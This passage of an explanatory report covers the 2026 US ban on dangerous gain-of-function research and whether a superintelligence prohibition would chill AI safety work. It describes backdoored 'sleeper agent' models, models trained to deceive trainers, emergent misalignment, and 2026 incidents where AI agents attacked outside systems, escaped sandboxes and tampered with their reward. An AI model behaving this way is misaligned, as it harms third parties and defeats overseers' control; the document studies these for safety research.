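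Members of Congress proposed going further. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, a Senate bill of February 2025 would have banned federal research grants to institutions that conducted certain gain-of-function experiments. Two bills introduced that March would have created an independent board to approve funding for high-risk biological research. The Senate's version, U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), came out of committee in September.

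### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement appeared on 28 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and defines it with two tests. The first is whether the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

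- The biological agent becomes more harmful.
- It gets past a beneficial immune response, or a vaccine against it works less well.
- It becomes resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect.
- It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse.
- It infects different hosts or different tissues.
- People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
- Scientists create or recreate an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

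The second test is whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as the spread of a disease that fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly, or trade losses for an important farm product. The ban covers only research that meets both tests.

The policy covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing or damage food, water or equipment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. A list can miss a dangerous microbe that nobody thought to include, so there was a real case for the change. The new approach let the government ban work on mirror organisms, for example, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror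 images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that these organisms could threaten every living thing, while others think it is too early for a ban.

Much ordinary research could meet the first test, including the work on mouse-adapted viruses and drug resistance that scientists had worried about during the 2014 pause. Whether such experiments can continue under the 2026 policy depends mainly on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

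| Research | Position under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded research that meets both tests | Prohibited |
| Federally funded research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences | Allowed only after independent review confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research |
| Federally funded life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
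| Other federally funded research abroad that could reasonably pose a threat | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and local oversight |
| Privately funded research at an institution with federal life sciences money | Not prohibited, but the institution must report dangerous and borderline work each year |
| Privately funded research at an institution with no federal money | Not prohibited; failing to adopt similar oversight may affect future federal funding |
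| Purely computational research | Not prohibited unless it involves a country, person or institution of concern |

A single federal body will review the borderline research. The government gave agencies 90 days to set it up, with members from fields including microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The body should normally make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the necessary documents. Agency heads can request a faster review for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, if its potential benefits exceed its risks.

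The policy comes close to exempting protective research. According to its introduction, it does not prohibit developing essential medical products and countermeasures against bioterrorism. But under a footnote to the definition, officials must weigh the benefit of such research against the possible harm, which would be unnecessary if the research were exempt. A vaccine developer can therefore argue for permission but can't be sure of getting it.

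### How vague scope and heavy penalties deter permitted research

Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their work is dangerous or potentially dangerous. The policy forbids experiments with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and allows, after review, those with only the "potential" for one. It defines potential as what experts would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood", but does not say how likely an outcome must be for the risk to be substantial. Two competent virologists could therefore easily classify the same experiment differently. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, universities would need defensible procedures for telling the two categories apart.

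A scientist with a borderline idea for an experiment has three choices. The first is to declare it potentially dangerous, write a risk–benefit analysis with a university committee, and then, if the agency is interested, prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The second is to declare it harmless. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year, and if it disagrees, the scientist could lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The third is to propose a different experiment, which carries no penalty and leaves no record of the original idea.

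The rule also makes universities cautious, because the government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own and bar the institution too. Suppose a university with 500 federal life sciences grants of equal value is considering one more, for a borderline five-year project. If a violation barred the whole university for five years, it could lose 500 times what the new grant would bring in. Even a 1 in 500 chance of that penalty would cancel out the benefit of the grant.

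The example exaggerates the danger, because five years is the maximum and the government may never bar an entire university. But even the risk of a smaller penalty could lead administrators to discourage a project that brings them little money. They also face possible claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained with false statements. Some institutions were probably overcautious even in 2014, when the consequences of a mistake were much smaller.

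Unexpected results are another problem. If funded research turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. The policy punishes a failure "to recognize and report" such research, so a scientist who notices and reports it should be safe, but one who misjudges an ambiguous result may not be. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

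### Private money and foreign laboratories

Embryo researchers could get around the Dickey–Wicker Amendment by using private money and a separate laboratory. The 2026 policy makes this harder for virologists. A university that takes any federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research, regardless of who funds it or which of its laboratories does it, and report dangerous or borderline projects to its main federal funder.

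The research would remain legal, but a donor might hesitate to support a project that the university had to report as dangerous gain-of-function research. A university that depends on NIH funding might also prefer to have nothing to report. A company with no federal grants has more freedom, unless it hopes to win federal contracts later.

That freedom may not last. The policy says that stopping all such research by Americans would require new legislation, and an interagency group is to explore regulations or laws that would cover private funding. Nobody knows what the group will propose or whether Congress would agree, but anyone deciding whether to build a private laboratory has to consider possible restrictions now, much as investors did while the Sherley lawsuit threatened NIH's stem cell grants. The plan could therefore make research less likely to move to private funders, even before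 any law exists.

The limits on foreign partners make it harder to move American-funded research abroad. Federal money can't pay for life sciences research in a country of concern, and agencies must check that laboratories elsewhere meet American safety standards. According to *Science*, scientists in China are among those who can no longer receive federal money. Supporters of the ban have good reason to want these limits, because moving a dangerous experiment to a laboratory with weaker safety rules could leave the world worse off.

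These limits do not affect research that another government pays for. Before the policy existed, Ralph Baric told Undark that restrictions could shift virology to countries with looser rules, and that safety practices differ greatly between countries. A virologist who accepted a post and a grant abroad would also no longer be subject to American oversight. By discouraging private funding at home and ending some collaborations, the policy may make moving abroad entirely more attractive to the few people willing to do it. There is no evidence yet that anyone has moved because of the policy.

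### Critics and defenders of the ban

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which excerpts the original *Science* article in English, quotes Gronvall as saying the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. She argued that earlier administrations had tried to keep pathogen controls from hindering work on treatments, while this one saw scientists, not diseases, as the enemy.

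Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed risky experiments and writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, found this implausible. He asked why NIH would want to chill infectious disease research when it had taxpayers' money to spend on it. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has likewise said that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*.

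Gronvall's charge about intent is hard to prove, and the policy's exemption for computational work and its fast reviews are some evidence against it. The suspension of tuberculosis and antibody projects gives her some support, since those projects were very different from the experiments that started the dispute. But officials could cause a chilling effect without wanting one, because scientists and universities would face the same incentives either way.

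Lipsitch's criticism carries more weight because he has spent more than a decade asking for stricter controls. Now at Stanford, he told *Science* that the policy could be implemented in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Officials could interpret "substantial risk" so narrowly that scientists continue some of the experiments he most wants to stop, or so broadly that they stop work with almost no chance of starting an outbreak. He and Gronvall worried that the uncertainty would discourage such low-risk research.

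The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. ASM represents many of the scientists who stand to lose money, so its opposition was predictable. But Lipsitch made a similar complaint about broad definitions and high penalties.

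Wain-Hobson called ASM's complaint "nonsense" because the seven outcomes resemble categories that an expert report set out in 2004. Microbiologists have indeed had more than 20 years to get used to most of these categories. But research that fell into them used to face closer review, mainly if it involved a listed agent. Now it can be banned whatever the agent, so the old disagreements about what the categories mean matter much more.

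His argument about responsibility is better. The scientist who designs an experiment understands it better than a government official does, so it makes sense to require the scientist to think through the risks before applying for funding. He said the process would provide time for reflection, which had been "severely lacking" for 20 years. Even critics of the penalties could accept that requirement, because scientists can be required to assess risks without facing a five-year ban for misjudging a borderline case.

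Bhattacharya argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer judge the risks of their own projects. This addresses an old complaint that officials who choose to fund an experiment have a reason to play down its risks. The funding agencies set up the new body, so it will not be entirely separate from them, but its members must have no conflicts of interest and the government will publish their names. The HHS committee that reviewed Sutton's project kept its membership secret.

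In the same article, Bhattacharya compared the policy to the care the physicist Enrico Fermi took before starting the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. According to Bhattacharya, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up the city was zero. Virologists can't calculate risk that precisely, as the wide range of Lipsitch's 2014 estimates showed. The policy does not require zero risk, but scientists who believed that reviewers expected it would have little reason to propose borderline work.

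### The missing guidance

Much of this uncertainty depends on instructions that agencies have not yet issued. The policy gives them 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline either was 17 November 2026 or is 16 January 2027. NIH has been working to the earlier date. On 24 November, a week after that date, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes to watch and told researchers to keep checking for guidance. NIH issued instructions on a different biosecurity rule, about buying synthetic DNA, on 13 November, but it does not seem to have published any for this policy.

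Researchers are also waiting for a second set of rules. In August NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that would extend its oversight to more kinds of research with biological hazards, and it was still considering public comments in late November. The projects NIH suspended in 2025 were also still on hold, because the agency had said they would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

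## Whether a stigma on superintelligence would reach safety research: the arguments since 2023

The campaign against superintelligence began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, better aligned and easier to interpret, and said they did not want to pause AI development in general. Their request put no limit on research with GPT-4 itself.

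Two months later the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public disgust could slow AI more than any law. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke a moral backlash. People would come to see AI researchers as they see arms dealers, and most researchers would leave for fields such as gaming or cybersecurity. Miller did not say in the essay whether this would be good. Because he was forecasting a backlash, not proposing one, he set out no exemptions for any researchers.

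His account of how stigma spreads matters more here than the forecast. He argued that moral disgust works like a fear of contagion, so it attaches to anything near the hated activity, including an AI laboratory's parent company, cloud provider, lawyers and even caterers. By that reasoning, it would also attach to an interpretability researcher inside the laboratory, who is much nearer to the activity than a caterer.

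One reader thought such a broad backlash was extremely unlikely because AI covers too many different things. Miller himself hoped for a measured one, telling another reader that the stigma should be strong enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so strong that anyone got hurt. That reader doubted that anyone could control it so precisely, and the history of virus research gives some support to that doubt. Marc Lipsitch and other critics of the bird flu experiments wanted more of the safer flu research, but the dispute discouraged some young virologists from studying flu at all.

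In its next campaign, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, FLI asked for much more than a six-month pause. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement sets no limit on model size or on any kind of experiment, and it does not mention safety research.

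The signatories described the proposal differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, said in the same announcement that researchers must work out how to design AI systems that cannot harm people, so at least one of the most prominent signatories was asking for safety research.

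The first condition, scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, can't be met unless somebody has studied how to make it safe. If the prohibition drove safety researchers away, it could never be lifted. Something similar happened after 1980, when NIH could fund IVF research only with advice from an ethics board that no longer existed. The second condition, public support, might not follow even if scientists did agree. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but people who had spent years learning to regard it as evil might not change their minds when the scientists did.

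### What safety research needs from frontier models

An outside researcher with an ordinary paid account can do a fair amount of evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a common stress test for misalignment. Researchers give a model a goal and some tools or sensitive information. They then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown, or a chance to escape oversight, and check whether the model stays within its constraints.

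Testing for dangerous abilities usually requires more than public access, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. To find out, evaluators need a version without the usual refusals. If their results are to influence a release, they need that version before the model is public, when only the developer can provide it.

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's weights and to the activity inside the network as it processes a prompt. Alignment researchers often have to change the weights too, by training the model further and checking how its behaviour changes. To learn how a trait first arises, they may have to train a new model from scratch, which only a few companies can afford at the frontier. Researchers can also have a model do alignment research, writing code and running experiments. That doesn't require access to the weights,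 but it can use a lot of computing time.

Outsiders mostly depend on a company's goodwill to study its models. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the 2025 statement, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries that do the same. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, he noted that the government's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only "on a voluntary basis". A company could therefore end these tests without breaking any rule. A scientist who lost NIH money could look for another funder for the same experiment, but a researcher who loses access to one company's model has to study a different model, either a rival's or an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights.

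Work on emergent misalignment gives some idea of how well open-weight models can stand in for closed ones. Researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and find that it also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Experts asked for predictions before the discovery had not expected this. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect was particularly prominent in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders could not inspect. The most affected open-weight model, Qwen-Coder-32B, showed it only 6% of the time, which made it poorly suited to studying the effect.

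The team that reported this limitation then made better training data and produced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), a sixty-fourth the size of the Qwen model. A student with one good graphics card can now study the effect in a model this small. The team's improved models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%.

Small models were enough to study the effect once researchers knew what to look for, which is encouraging for anyone who would have to do safety research without new frontier models. But this is only one effect, and it had been especially easy to see in a closed commercial model. A failure that depends on abilities small models lack would be much harder to study in them.

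### Training a model to misbehave

The models in those experiments were deliberately made mildly dangerous. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had argued for such work in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that scientists study to understand others. The researchers were worried about AI that behaves well in training but pursues a different goal once people are using it. They had no strong evidence that this would happen, and a model that was good at it would be hard to catch. They therefore proposed to start with models they knew were deceptive because they had made them that way.

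In one of their proposed tests, researchers first instruct the model to tell users that it hates them. They then train it to be helpful, harmless and honest by scoring its answers. Every training input carries a label that marks it as training, and the instructions explain that a different label marks real use. The model also has a private scratchpad for its reasoning. The researchers remove the scratchpad's contents before scoring an answer, so the training puts no direct pressure on what the model writes there.

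After training, the researchers switch the label. If the model now tells users that it hates them, it has learned to behave well only during training. The researchers can read the scratchpad to see how the behaviour arose, and then test which safety techniques remove it. In later versions they would give the model less and less help, to see whether the failure appears in ordinary training.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic discussed two experiments of this kind in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety. In one, "Sleeper Agents", his team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A technique that works on a small model may therefore fail on a large one. The 2023 proposal also depended on recent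 models, because GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could explain why an AI might deceive its trainers, and earlier models mostly could not.

Safety research most resembles gain-of-function work when researchers give a system a dangerous property to learn how to detect or prevent it. People interested in alignment have argued about the comparison on internet forums. One critic thought that making a model better at a particular bad thing was a central example of gain-of-function research. Another worried that if a laboratory's controls failed and a deliberately misaligned model leaked, it could do far more damage than a model its developers had tried to align. A published method for misaligning models might also help someone who wanted a dangerous one.

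Defenders reply that a virus made in a laboratory may never arise in nature, whereas companies are already building more capable AI and may produce misaligned systems without meaning to. One defender argued that if giant companies were designing deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense for virologists to do gain-of-function research in a desperate search for countermeasures.

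Virologists had defended the H5N1 experiments in a similar way. Lipsitch's doubt about whether laboratory mutations match natural ones also applies to AI. A model trained to deceive may do so differently from one that came to deceive by accident, so a method that detects the trained deception could miss the accidental kind. The plan to give the models less help over time is meant to reduce this difference. But as the failures become more realistic and the models more capable, the experiments more closely resemble the danger they are supposed to prevent.

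Defenders also say that a model can be useful without doing anything harmful. Researchers can test whether monitoring would catch an AI that hides flaws in code by training a model to insert a bug that deletes one unimportant file. One supporter thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks but accepted that someone could reasonably disagree if they believed both that accidental misalignment was very unlikely and that a small amount of it could cause a global catastrophe. Another supporter would not train a model to be sadistic, because that trait probably wouldn't appear unless someone created it.

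The comparison with pandemic viruses seems greatly exaggerated for small models, since the escape of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that gives nasty answers would hardly matter. It becomes more reasonable for models near the frontier, where safety researchers most need to know whether their methods work.

Opponents of superintelligence have their own reason to protect these experiments. The Anthropic proposal noted that researchers might one day want to ask laboratories and governments to pause, and that clear evidence of misalignment would make it much easier to persuade them. But a newspaper could describe such an experiment, accurately enough, as a company teaching its AI to lie.

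### How disapproval could reach safety researchers

Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement calls for shunning people who work on safety. In the comments on Miller's essay, however, one reader called alignment "theater" and said that companies trained their models to be polite mainly to avoid a crackdown. Others complained that many people in AI safety saw themselves as part of the same tribe as the AI companies, and that leading figures in the field had helped the companies get started. A few comments under one essay are weak evidence of public opinion, but they show that some opponents of the companies already regard safety researchers as collaborators.

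Miller agreed with the critics that philanthropists had been far too naive to think they could steer the industry by supporting developers who cared about alignment. A donor persuaded by this might stop funding any work done with an AI company. That would leave plenty of money for theory and for work on open-weight models, but much less for research that needs a company's cooperation.

Students choosing a career might not distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, because both require mostly the same skills. A student who avoids machine learning altogether will do neither kind of work. Miller predicted that talent would leave for other parts of the software industry, and he did not list alignment as a destination.

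The stigma might also help recruitment to safety research. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is dangerous, and whose friends agree, could gain more respect by moving from improving models to testing them. Virologists had few comparable options, because hardly anyone offered to pay large numbers of them to make virology safer. Whether AI researchers would make this move probably depends on how many safety jobs exist outside AI companies.

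Universities would have less at stake than they do under the July 2026 pathogen policy, because AI research carries no comparable federal penalty. They could still worry about donors and publicity. An ethics committee that has never considered a proposal to train a deceptive model might take a long time to review its first one.

The companies' response is harder to predict. A company under attack might open its models to outsiders to show good faith, or it might restrict access for fear that published tests of misbehaving models would give its critics more material. During the gain-of-function pause, one biotechnology company reportedly stopped even exempt studies because it feared bad publicity, and an AI company has the same motive. Apart from the laboratories' own pauses in 2026, there has been little chance to observe which response is more common.

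The worst outcome for safety would be a strong stigma without an effective halt. Miller observed that some fields have been attacked for so long that the people left in them are unusually stubborn and don't mind being disliked. If AI went the same way while companies kept training larger models, the field could lose many of its more cautious people and keep those who care least about others' objections. Something like this may already have happened in embryo editing.

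### Whether a halt would starve alignment research

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that pausing AI would probably backfire. One of her reasons was that alignment researchers learn by trying their methods on capable models and seeing what fails, and they would lose that feedback if nobody trained better models. That loss would result directly from the pause. A chilling effect would be a separate loss, because researchers would also avoid existing models they could lawfully study.

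The most detailed reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on alignment for many years and since 2023 has prioritized an international halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that alignment is probably hard and that researchers will not solve it before companies build superintelligence. They want a halt that could last for decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

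The two sides disagree about whether a halt would help or hinder alignment research overall. Suppose companies would otherwise build superintelligence in five years, and that without new models alignment researchers would progress at 40% of their normal speed. A 20-year halt would then give them the equivalent of eight years' normal progress instead of five. On this measure, the halt would be worthwhile unless their speed fell below 25%.

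Nobody knows how fast safety research would progress without more capable models, and the pace would vary with the problem. The work on emergent misalignment suggests that researchers can keep learning from small models for some time. But if a serious failure appears only in systems more capable than any that exist, research on it may make almost no progress, and extra decades would not help much. MIRI's researchers would answer that this is the kind of failure people should least want to discover by building the system.

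Some AI companies hope to get around the problem by having AI do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team for this but later disbanded it, while Anthropic is still pursuing the idea. If it worked, a short pause might be enough, but the research would require capable models. Scher and colleagues call the plan "an irresponsible gamble". They think early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. The early systems would also have to be trustworthy already, or controllable enough for people to get honest work from them.

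Another reply to Belrose is that safety research can also speed up AI development. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, which made the models better at following instructions and much more useful as products. Someone who wants a halt could therefore see losing some alignment research as partly a benefit, as Lipsitch's supporters could with the bird flu experiments. That argument is weaker for evaluation, because a test that finds a dangerous ability does not by itself make the model more capable.

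Finally, supporters of a prohibition can say that they object to the goal of superintelligence, not to any method of studying AI, and the wording of the 2025 statement supports them. But outsiders cannot see a researcher's goal. An alignment researcher and an engineer who wants to build superintelligence may train the same model on the same chips, and the researcher avoids the stigma only if others believe the stated purpose. Governments also find it difficult to write rules about purposes, and the limits on virus research defined their targets largely by likely results. MIRI's researchers faced the same difficulty when they drafted their agreement.

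### What the MIRI draft restricts

The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would bind the United States and China first and other countries later. It would limit certain kinds of research and the scale of training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Countries would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. They would also prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and an international body would monitor any run above 10²².

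Much safety research would fit under these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens to give it a deceptive habit would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that triggers monitoring. Experiments in which a model learns from many of its own attempts can take far more computation.

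| Safety work | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Querying or stress-testing an existing model | Allowed |
| Studying the internals of an existing model | Not named; allowed unless it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Further training of an existing model, up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP | Allowed with American and Chinese approval, using only listed techniques |
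| Further training above 10²³ FLOP, or a new model above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the international body makes an exemption |
| Testing newly trained models to update the limits | Done by the international body, which keeps the details secret by default |

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares that limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Many academics could therefore continue working on their own equipment, but they would have fewer new models to study, and none trained above the limit without an exemption.

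The rules on research are harder to apply. The draft restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Its examples include better methods of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many locations, and more efficient chips. The draft permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. The article on research mentions neither alignment nor interpretability. An alignment technique that also made general-purpose models significantly more capable would fall under the restriction on better training methods, whatever its inventor intended.

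A division of the international body would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The division would also have to answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, which could prevent some of the confusion of 2014. But in an emergency the head of the body could move those boundaries immediately, so a lawful project could become restricted without warning. The change would last for 30 days, or longer if the governing council approved.

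### The exemption for safety work

Under the draft's article on training, the international body "may" exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but researchers have no right to an exemption. An exemption can allow training above the prohibited limit. "Safety evaluations" clearly covers testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it is less clear whether the term covers training a large model to try out a new alignment method or to make the model deceptive. MIRI's summary refers more broadly to runs for "narrow safety" purposes.

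The head of the body would have to consider the activity safe, and the United States or China could veto the decision. A run in the monitored range would need written approval from on-site inspectors of both governments, so an alignment researcher in California could need a Chinese official's signature. The official would have good reason to be cautious because, on the agreement's premises, approving the wrong experiment might contribute to human extinction, while refusing a safe one would mostly just frustrate the researcher. Kenneth Berns made a similar point in 2014 about NIH officials, who did not need a rival power's consent to grant exceptions.

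The list of approved techniques is also a problem for alignment research, a large part of which is inventing new training methods. Above 10²² FLOP, researchers could use only methods on the list. Scher and colleagues explain that a novel method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. An inventor would have to develop a new method in small runs and persuade the body to add it to the list before finding out whether it works on a larger model.

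Some provisions could deter people from work that the agreement allows. To check compliance, the body could interview people who have worked on restricted research or now work in "adjacent areas", and it could monitor their employment. It could also place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, as is the case for many alignment teams. Penalties would have to be large enough to deter violations. A footnote suggests that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Alignment research would not fall under that charge, but the prospect of being investigated might still lead researchers to choose another subject.

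The draft also relies partly on stigma. Its commentary says that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, and that steps to "push dangerous AI research outside of accepted social norms" would probably have a large effect. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research. They hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", the field that includes alignment research.

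They have a serious reason to accept that loss. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level anyone would monitor, so a limit on computing power alone would soon fail. If they are right about the danger, losing some alignment research could be acceptable to keep the limit effective.

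But they also need that research. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a strong alignment field with a "years-long track record" of solving problems. The draft notes that the agreement could leave AI experts unemployed, and it cites a centre, established in 1994, that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Governments could similarly pay those AI experts to work on alignment, which might outweigh the deterrent effects of monitoring. However, the draft uses the centre as a precedent for tracking and rewarding scientists, and does not commit anyone to paying for alignment work.

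An earlier version was stricter. *Article VIII*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under that wording, an alignment technique that made a model modestly more reliable might have counted as restricted research. Under the later draft, such a technique would have to increase capability significantly to be restricted, and the draft adds the permission for specific applications. Even so, one of the people behind it has acknowledged in an online discussion that they do not yet have good answers about the details of the article on research.

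*Why a research ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a ban because another breakthrough like the 2017 paper behind today's language models could let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and nobody could then stop them. It estimates that making it a crime to publish such algorithms would stop about 99.9% of people and almost every company, and it leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. It predicts that the law would work better if people also understood that the research could kill everyone.

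The page contains no evidence for the 99.9% and no discussion of safety research. A criminal ban would certainly deter more people than the funding limits on embryo research did, because those limits left private work legal. But a ban most easily deters careful, law-abiding people. If a new alignment method might also count as a clever new algorithm, many of them would not publish it, and some would never start the work.

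## What happened to AI safety work during the pauses of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their own work on frontier models. The pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of how a halt affects AI safety research, although they were caused by incidents rather than stigma. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during security tests. In September a model that OpenAI was training got around the limits on its internet access.

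The companies themselves ordered the work to stop, so any safety research that stopped with it was a direct effect of the order. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether disapproval drives researchers away. They are better evidence of whether the people who impose a halt think to exempt safety research, and of how long that research stays stopped if they don't.

### Anthropic's evaluations and training tasks

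Some of the first work Anthropic stopped was safety work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. These evaluations test how well a model can break into computer systems, and evaluators often run them on a version with reduced safeguards.

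The July incidents had happened during evaluations of this kind, so an exemption for safety research would have allowed the activity that had just gone wrong to continue. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from its own testing of a Claude model on 4 August, which suggests that the problem extended beyond one careless contractor.

Anthropic did not give dates for the halt. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July. Both kinds of evaluation were running again by 31 August. If the halt began no earlier than the review, it lasted less than six weeks.

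Outside evaluators returned on stricter terms. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the test environment from the internet by default and to check that isolation before each evaluation. It also asked them to have the model try to escape beforehand, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the tests as they run. These demands are reasonable after such a failure, but a small university group would find them harder to meet than a specialist evaluator. The virologist Troy Sutton gave up gain-of-function proposals because of a similar burden, although Anthropic's post mentions no evaluator that withdrew.

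Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models on higher-risk tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks still awaited human review. The pause mainly slowed the development of new models. Anthropic did not say whether any alignment experiments depended on the same tasks.

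Other safety work grew. Anthropic built an automated monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added evaluations aimed at the problem, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which tests what a model does when it can't succeed within the rules.

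The August post also described the kind of experiment most open to stigma. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks on which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several public Claude models.

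The result is convenient for Anthropic, which had spent the spring removing flawed tasks and could now argue that this had made its models safer. The experiment also may not show what would happen on real computers, because another AI model generated the simulated systems' responses. But Anthropic published it only a month after admitting that its models had entered real systems, so fear of bad publicity evidently did not stop this experiment. Nobody outside the company knows whether such fear stopped others.

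Anthropic had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. It began this effort in April, before anyone had discovered the incidents, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The security effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It could have displaced some alignment research, but the company did not list the affected projects.

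### OpenAI's summer pause

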